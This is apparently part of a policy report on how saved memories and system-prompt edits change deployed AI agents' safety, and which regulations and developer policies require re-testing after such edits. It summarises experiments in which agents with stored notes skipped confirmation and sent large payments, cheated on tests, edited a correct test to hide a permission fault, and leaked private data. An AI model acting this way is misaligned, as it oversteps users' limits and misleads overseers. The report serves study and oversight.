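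On AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without correct answers to learn from, the average still reached 57.2%, because whether the model's programs ran provided feedback. On two financial tests, the average rose from 69.1% to 81.9%. Poor feedback could lower scores. When ACE learned during the financial tests without correct answers, the score on one of them fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

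All these tests measure whether the model finishes a task or gets an answer right. Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests or asks before it acts. The counters don't measure this either, so an item such as "Skip the confirmation step" could get a high helpful count if confirmation doesn't affect the task's score.

A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also lets the model revise how it edits the context. It learned 13.6 times faster than ACE, and again the reported gains are in performance and efficiency. Its contexts ran from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. The longest are the length of a short novel, and no one will read that much before every update.

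### What accumulated memory does to safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of other systems that learn from their own experience. They had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and summarise its strategies, then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with its own summaries in the context, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries, the agent neither refused nor did what the attacker wanted.

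An added instruction telling the model that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. This reversed about a quarter of the drop in refusals that other added text had caused.

Shao and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated customer-service job. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, it refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the measurements are rough, but they suggest that drift may not be gradual.

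They also gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a small program, for instance to unpack an archive. The second was a similar task in which carelessness could do damage. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of these cases the program was flawed, and in the rest the agents used it without the necessary checks. An agent that wrote a new program for the second task might have made the same mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

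Adding a model's past experience to its context can make it less safe because of the content of the added text rather than its length. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models collected experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out harmful tasks more often. In one test of web-browsing agents, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful tasks at first, 51% with its experience in the context, and 38% when the researchers replaced the experience with ordinary instructions of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

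Some of the increase in unsafe cases came from actions that used to fail and now worked, rather than from a loss of caution. In a simulated household, this was the main cause of up to 39% of a model's newly unsafe cases, because the stored experience had corrected the format of its output. Memories of refusing harmful tasks limited the increase, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

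Records from live use can also be misleading. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's mailbox. Violations such as leaks of private information piled up over time, but they also piled up in a version without memory, because the emails were growing more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 exchanges and asked the assistant the same 40 questions with each copy and with no memory.

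In simulated offices, violations caused by memory rose to 30–50% for systems that searched widely through old material, while a system that favoured recent exchanges stayed at about 10–20%. A typical violation was using one patient's details in a reply about another. The test questions had already caused at least one system to fail in a pilot, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use. Rates also rose with random questions, but were lower.

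A single note can be enough to change how an agent behaves. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session with the note loaded, the agent received a task with much higher stakes. Its system prompt still included instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

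According to one note, the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The next task was to apply the settings for a month-end payment run, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten trials without the note and sent the money in all ten trials with it.

The table gives the share of runs in which each model acted without checking with the user, averaged over 200 simulated scenarios from coding and everyday life.

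| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Part of the problem is how models write notes. Another model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. But transcripts, which add nothing to the user's words, also raised the rates, so models apply even accurate records too broadly.

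Newer models did better here, but not on every task. In another experiment, agents made ten legitimate repairs to outdated software tests, then faced a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification and can be passed only by cheating. With its notes, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs, up from 29% without them, while Fable 5 went from 18% to 19%. In a separate task, a faulty permission check gave unknown users administrator rights, and a correct test exposed the fault. In 33 of 60 runs, agents with notes altered the test to make it pass, compared with none of the 15 runs without notes.

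Liang and colleagues chose every later task to fall outside the note's proper scope, so their rates do not estimate how often this happens to real users. Their tests also loaded a single note, while deployed agents pick from many memories.

### 120,000 versions a year

A developer with 10,000 business customers who each edit their system prompt once a month would have 120,000 new versions a year, or about 330 a day. If each version took an hour to review, the developer would need about 70 full-time reviewers, and they would only have read the prompts, not tested how the model responds to them. Sending 500 test questions to every version would produce 60 million replies a year to mark. If the tests wrongly flagged 1% of harmless edits, staff would have about 1,200 false alarms a year to investigate.

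Developers would also often ask the wrong questions. A developer with 10,000 customers is unlikely to know that one of them sells descaler and needs its assistant to give out the poison centre's number. Prompts are only the first route in the table, and if each customer has 1,000 users with saved memories, the model works with ten million different contexts.

An agent can use everything its installed skills allow, so two skills that are each acceptable may not be acceptable together. For example, one skill might read private files and another might post to a website, so an agent with both could publish the files. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) sorts what skills can do into eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and lists ten forbidden combinations. With twenty installed skills, there are 190 pairs to check.

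The developer and its customers therefore have to divide the work, and current products divide it differently. With one of Anthropic's memory tools, the model only requests that something be stored or read. The customer's application does the storing and is responsible for keeping the model inside the permitted folder. On its hosted service, Anthropic supplies the storage and logs, and the customer decides what agents retain. OpenAI checks the definitions of public tools, but expects a supplier whose update breaks something to roll the update back without waiting for a review.

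None of these documents specifies who must re-check safety after a change. We would divide the task according to who has the necessary knowledge. The developer knows the weights and can test them under many kinds of prompt, including the most provocative. It can also build limits that hold regardless of what a customer writes. The customer knows its users and their risks, so it should keep the safety case for its own assistant, trace its own edits and approve the skills and tools it installs. It should also be responsible for what the assistant remembers, because a user who says "don't keep warning me" is not proposing a change to a tested system.

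Whoever changes a model's weights or its prompt should generally test the two together. A customer such as a cleaning company can do this when it edits its prompt, but a developer that replaces the weights cannot test them with 10,000 customers' prompts. The developer can instead notify customers and keep the old version running while they repeat their own tests.

### What the available controls catch

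Software outside the model protects most firmly against forbidden actions. If the payment system had required the user to confirm any new account, the note about not asking would have made no difference. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps ask permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes, and administrators can set the defaults for a business. Such limits work only where the software enforces them. A skill's author can list the tools it may use, but Li et al. found that Claude Code applies the list while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it, so the same skill can have more access in one program than in the other.

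Access limits do not stop an assistant from giving bad advice. Liang and colleagues also had users ask for kindness after a painful event, such as failing an exam. When given notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the errors in users' mathematics, up from 22%. An access limit would not have protected the permission check either, because the agent was allowed to edit the test.

Records of origin help people find and undo a bad instruction. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, and lets the customer restore an earlier version. An investigator could compare a memory with what the user said. Such a log does not by itself prevent bad instructions, and Anthropic gives no measurements of its effect on safety. It is also less useful when a system blends its sources. In an example from Al-Tawaha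 and colleagues, an assistant read two authorised emails about severance pay, one for £15,000 and one for £25,000. It summarised them as a range, then promised a third employee £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

Reading the notes is also a weak check. Agents acted unsafely in 79% of runs with notes that a judge had rated fairly narrow, compared with 86% with the broadest notes. Liang and colleagues conclude that people should judge any remedy by the agent's behaviour and not only by the text.

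That finding also limits what a company can gain by requiring approval only for instructions that widen permissions. Such a rule would exempt most of the 120,000 edits from review, and it would have caught the pharmacy's renewal tool. OpenAI treats tools in a similar way, holding additions for checks but not deletions. But the rule would miss the notes from one version of the experiment, in which the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". Those notes granted no permissions, yet Sonnet 4.6 then acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. Approving skills one at a time would likewise miss a pair that is dangerous only in combination.

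Anthropic's "dreaming" feature reviews an agent's past sessions on a schedule and reorganises its memory. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can let the changes take effect automatically or inspect them first. Automatic updating is tempting because memory is useful. The retailer Rakuten, for example, told Anthropic that it had cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%.

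Periodic tests can find effects that nobody spotted in the text. A company could follow the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues by freezing a copy of the memory, asking a fixed set of questions with and without it, and making sure the test doesn't change the live memory. Liang and colleagues add that the questions should include tasks unrelated to what the agent remembers. With monthly tests, a sudden collapse like the one in the refund experiment could still go unnoticed for several weeks. A developer would have to test a sample of customers' assistants, and if none of 300 chosen at random failed, about 100 of the 10,000 could still be failing.

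Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in a university registrar's office. Judging by their scores, roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical office and three in five in the registrar's office. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, where violations are rarer.

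The evidence for expiry dates is only indirect. The system that favoured recent exchanges stayed safer as its history grew, but it also kept the original wording instead of summaries, which may explain some of the difference. Expiry is too slow to prevent harm that starts at once. After a single session of repairing tests, Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% of the faults in a set of broken safeguards, compared with 11% without memory. Expiry also deletes information worth keeping, such as a customer's allergy to an ingredient. We would let permissions and shortcuts lapse at the end of the task and keep facts like the allergy until the user removes them, though we know of no test of this rule.

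## When rules and company policies require a new assessment

The main AI rules in the European Union and the United States, and the safety policies of the largest developers, require new tests after changes they describe in broad terms, such as a "material" change or a "substantial modification". They do not specifically list edits to a system prompt, and the company that makes the edit usually decides whether it fits the term.

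Suppose a developer of one of the most capable models makes two edits to the system prompt of its own chat app without changing the model's weights. The first adds "Answer in at most 60 words." The second replaces an instruction to refuse laboratory questions about dangerous viruses with "Answer such questions in full if the user claims to be a scientist." The second edit clearly deserves more attention than the first, but some rules don't require the developer to review it.

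### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have them.

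Every signatory has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The chapter doesn't apply to the cleaning company because it only rents a model.

Measure 1.2 of the chapter sets out two levels of assessment. Lighter-touch evaluations, which can be automated, take place at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in writing. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the compute the model uses to answer, or the model's "affordances", such as the tools it can use. A signatory could make any edit to the lines about refusals a trigger point, but the chapter does not require this.

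A full assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add protections and start again. A signatory must complete one before it first puts the model on the market. It must complete another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", though it can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. For most risks and test methods, the chapter treats at least 20 working days as a suitable time for testing, so even a one-line instruction could require about a month of tests.

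The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office. Measure 7.6 lists examples of grounds for updating the report:

- a condition that the signatory had said would defeat its justification has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially;
- its use, or the way other software incorporates it, has changed materially;
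- a serious incident or a near miss has occurred;
- new findings suggest that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

The chapter clearly covers more than retraining. It illustrates the second ground with further training, "access to additional tools" and more compute for each answer, and the last two don't change the model's weights. A signatory that gave its own assistant something like the pharmacy's renewal tool would have to consider whether the tool materially changed the risks. It is less clear whether the chapter covers an edit that adds only words.

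The deadline depends on whether such an edit is "a deliberate change to a model". If it is, and it undermines the justification, the signatory must finish the full assessment and update the report before release. For other grounds, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of them. The chapter's glossary treats "versions with different safety and/or security mitigations" as versions of one model. An instruction to refuse questions about viruses is a safety mitigation, so we infer that weakening it creates a new version, even with the same weights. Assessments must also consider the foreseeable software around the model. One argument for the looser deadline is that the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, and a chat app with its prompt is a system. We know of no ruling on the point.

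The stricter deadline applies only if the edit undermines the justification, which depends on the evidence behind it. The chapter requires signatories to test dangerous capabilities with strong prompting, and to give the testers versions with the fewest protections where appropriate. An edit to the chat app's prompt doesn't invalidate those results. But signatories must also test whether their protections work, and if the developer relied on the model's refusals, the virus line removes that support. If a separate filter blocks dangerous biology whatever the prompt contains, the justification may still hold. The word limit is unlikely to affect the justification in either case, unless a monitor works less well on short answers.

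A developer can largely settle in advance which prompt edits call for an updated report. Measure 7.2 requires it to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the list includes "the prompt no longer tells the model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses", removing that instruction is a ground for updating the report. If the developer leaves that condition out, it can still argue that the edit was immaterial.

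The AI Office can request documents, but the chapter does not require its approval before a release. The signatory decides whether to release, and sends the Office any updated report within five working days of confirming it. As part of meeting the rule on responsibilities, a company can have an executive who does not run research or products monitor how it manages these risks. Marketing staff could then propose a word limit, but someone without their stake in it would oversee the assessment.

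### Which system prompts go in the report

Measure 7.1 requires signatories to state in the Model Report how they intend the model to behave. The statement must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt", although one model often runs with many system prompts.

In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that signatories must supply the prompts for all of their own systems that use the model, including websites, mobile apps and the API. He takes the requirement's purpose to be helping the AI Office judge whether protections match the risks, and argues that a single prompt could mislead the Office. For example, the prompt for Grok 4's chat app included an instruction to "pursue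 a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions, but the API prompt did not. He also argues that the report is itself one of the chapter's protections, and that protections must take account of the software around the model.

On Chan's reading, signatories generally need not report the prompts of other companies that build on the model. A developer cannot foresee those prompts before release, and the companies that write them often have no duties under this part of the Act. If the AI Office rejected his reading of Measure 7.1, it could still ask for the developer's own prompts under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep a detailed description of how their systems incorporate the model. Chan also suggests comparing the prompts a developer submits with those outsiders have extracted from the live product.

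Chan reads the duty to rank instructions narrowly. OpenAI's published specification for its models has more than 30 principles, and he counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of them. There would have to be about 41 principles to produce that many pairs, unless he counts each pair twice. He concludes that a signatory need only explain conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as one between being honest and withholding dangerous information. The brief is one researcher's interpretation and not legal advice, but its argument about the developer's own prompts is persuasive because the phrase "the system prompt" makes little sense for a model that has several.

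Even a complete set of prompts can go out of date. The chapter does not separately require signatories to submit each new prompt. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, and sooner only if something undermines the justification. An instruction like Claude Code's length limit, which lasted four days, could be added and removed between updates. The report must include a log of its own changes, with dates and version numbers, but that log does not have to record every prompt.

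### A version that is "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2.2 reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the signatory has already assessed. For each risk, three conditions apply:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new version scores no higher than the old one, apart from a negligible margin or an increase that adds no material risk.
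3. The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or protections that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

In such comparisons, "model" means a single version, so we infer that a developer could compare its chat app before and after an edit. The word limit would probably meet all three conditions. The line about viruses might meet the second, because it adds no knowledge to the model, but it fails the third because it weakens a protection. A company that ran only the quick tests would miss that weakened protection.

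A version that meets the conditions does not need outside evaluators, updates every six months or a published summary of its report. The signatory still has to address any reason for an earlier update.

The older version must qualify as a reference. If it was released after the code, it must have been through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. A developer therefore cannot use one lightly checked edit as the reference for the next and let small losses in safety add up unnoticed.

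### What the developers' own policies add

Developers' safety policies commonly state when and how often models must be evaluated, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The policies typically require evaluations during training, before release and after release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both a public summary of its framework under the EU code and its framework under California law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May. The rule for updating a Model Report follows the code's wording closely, but some of the details differ:

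| | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| A change in use or integration | A ground for an update if the change is material | An example of a ground if the change would "materially increase risk" |
| Every six months, for the most capable models | Send an updated report, with exceptions | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |

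The last row matters for the virus line. A model that answers more questions about viruses has the same capabilities as before but a different tendency. On the natural reading of the code, the developer can't claim that such a model is unchanged. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer could still claim this and might skip the six-monthly update. The difference may be an unintended result of summarising, since OpenAI has to give the AI Office its full framework. An edit that materially increased risk would require an update anyway.

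OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects the risks have materially changed. The framework defines severe harm partly by scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a broader role. In its April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends protections, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

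In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection for each stage of a model's life, including isolated test environments and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its protections must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. It also reports that OpenAI has delayed models that did not yet meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. But editing the prompt of a model that the public already uses does not move the model to a new stage. The safety case guidelines OpenAI published in September would not cover such an edit either, because they concern training. They call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most capable models.

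OpenAI publishes safety results between major releases. Its *Deployment safety* lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 and another for GPT-6.1 Terra. The list gives no rule for when an update needs an addendum and does not indicate whether either update consisted only of new instructions.

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing version 3.0 in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering "all publicly deployed models" and internal ones that could pose significant extra risks. With a schedule, nobody needs to decide whether an edit is material, but a dangerous instruction could be in use for months before the next report.

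The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy accounted for gradual change by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out a model's capabilities had accumulated. Better prompting could count as such work, but an added instruction that only loosened refusals would not clearly count.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first public release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Neither of the two edits obviously meets the criteria for later versions. An edit that loosens refusals makes existing knowledge easier to get, and a capability-based framework could miss it unless a separate check on protections caught it.

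METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template, contains the wording that best suits a prompt edit. Its imaginary developer repeats the full assessment after material changes to a model's "configurations", capabilities or tendencies. The developer also runs lighter evaluations after each phase of training that follows the main run, and before giving the model new tools. METR offers this as an example of how to meet the rules, not as its own recommendation. The template quotes the Commission's guidelines, which treat a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the duty to assess it continues after release.

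### "Substantial modification" of a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in the water supply. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, accuracy and human oversight. These rules cover the whole system, so the assessment includes its prompt.

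Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system already on the market or in use needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Most providers of high-risk systems do their own assessments, so they are also the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

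The Act expressly exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in its technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. An assistant with fixed weights does not learn in this sense, but a change that the provider planned and assessed from the start also falls outside the general definition. We infer that a provider could list the prompt edits it expects to make and the tests that each must pass.

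Suppose a water company uses an assistant as a safety component that advises operators on chlorine. An added instruction limiting answers to 60 words might remove the reasons operators need to notice bad advice, which would affect human oversight. If the provider had not planned for the limit, it could be a substantial modification. Adding the instruction "Help operators silence chlorine alarms whenever they ask" would almost certainly be one.

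Customers can also acquire duties by writing a prompt. A company legally becomes a system's provider if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system or gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose. An employer that adds "Rank these applicants from best to worst" to an ordinary chatbot's prompt may therefore have to put the system through its first conformity assessment.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so providers need to check the date for their type of product.

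### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

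The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI's framework does not use the phrase. Its criteria for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU's AI Act, so it is unclear whether OpenAI applies the same criteria in California.

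The law's definition of a covered model hints that a modification means a change to the weights, because the 10²⁶ calculations include those for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. On that reading, neither edit produces a modified model. The argument for including the virus line is that the public would be using a product that no longer had the protections described in its published risk summary. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, so a company that promised to reassess after such an edit would have to do so.

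### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. It regulates medical devices, including some software, and a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law from December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI software describes three parts:

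1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and install each change, including the results that a change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The normal rules apply to changes outside the plan.

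A hypothetical medical app that explains blood-sugar readings shows how this could work for a prompt. The description allows any reply limit from 40 to 120 words. The protocol requires testing the app on 1,000 dangerous readings at each of four limits, 40, 60, 80 and 120 words. At each limit, at least 995 replies must tell the patient to get urgent help. The impact assessment identifies the main risk, which is that a short reply will leave out this advice. If the manufacturer later wants a 60-word limit, the protocol already specifies which tests to run and what counts as a pass.

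Whether a plan can cover free-text instructions depends on how much the writer can vary them. A template with blanks to fill in is the easiest to limit. If the blanks allow five maximum lengths, three reading levels and four languages, the prompt has 60 versions, and the manufacturer can test them all. A writer choosing freely from 1,000 words could make 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be too many sensible ones to test.

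A list of approved sentences falls between the two. The manufacturer can test each sentence, but ten optional sentences produce 1,024 possible prompts, and two sentences that are harmless separately may conflict when used together. The plan would have to limit how many can be active at once or specify tests for combinations.

We would fix the subject and form of an edit in advance and then test the exact words. Permitting any wording that passes the tests might seem simpler and would give prompt writers the most freedom, but the test set would be the only boundary. An instruction to "sound reassuring" might pass every test about urgent advice and still lead patients to ignore milder symptoms that nobody had thought to include. Such a broad permission is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's guidance, which favours a limited number of specific changes. We know of no authorised plan that covers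 free-text instructions.

An instruction to stop recommending urgent help, or to suggest insulin doses the app used to withhold, would not belong in any such plan. It would raise a new risk and might give the device a new purpose, so the manufacturer should expect to make a new submission.

### The two edits compared

The table gives our reading of what each rule or policy requires. In the rows for high-risk systems and medical devices, we assume similar edits to the water company's assistant and the blood-sugar app, respectively.

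| Rule or policy | 60-word limit | Line that loosens refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably nothing before the next scheduled report | Clearly a check on whether the justification still holds; a full assessment and updated report if it relied on refusals |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably nothing | An updated report if the line materially increases risk |
| Anthropic's policy | Coverage in the next Risk Report | Coverage in the next Risk Report, and possibly sooner |
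| Google DeepMind's framework | Nothing | Possibly an assessment, though the edit adds no capability |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Possibly a new conformity assessment | Almost certainly a new conformity assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Possibly a new transparency report |
| FDA rules | Only the agreed tests if the plan covers the limit; otherwise possibly a new submission | Almost certainly a new submission |

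The two sets of rules that cover a whole product for a stated use impose the strongest duties. Rules for general-purpose models set a higher threshold for requiring a new assessment, because they concern catastrophes and only partly cover prompts. According to the re-check table, the main risk of a limit on response length is that the system leaves out warnings. If a chat app stops warning people about dangerous combinations of medicines, somebody may die, but this harm is not one of the four risks that every signatory to the EU code must assess, so the developer could reasonably conclude that the code requires nothing before release.

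An edit can also be too small to meet any trigger. If a developer loosens refusals in ten steps, it may judge each step immaterial. The EU code's six-monthly updates and Anthropic's Risk Reports offer some protection if their writers compare the current prompt with the last one the developer fully assessed.

None of the seven rows applies to the cleaning company. Other law, such as liability for unsafe products, may still apply, but none of these instruments requires the company to send its 500 poisoning reports again after adding a word limit. Anthropic's promise to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model goes further than any of them for routine edits, but it covers only one product.
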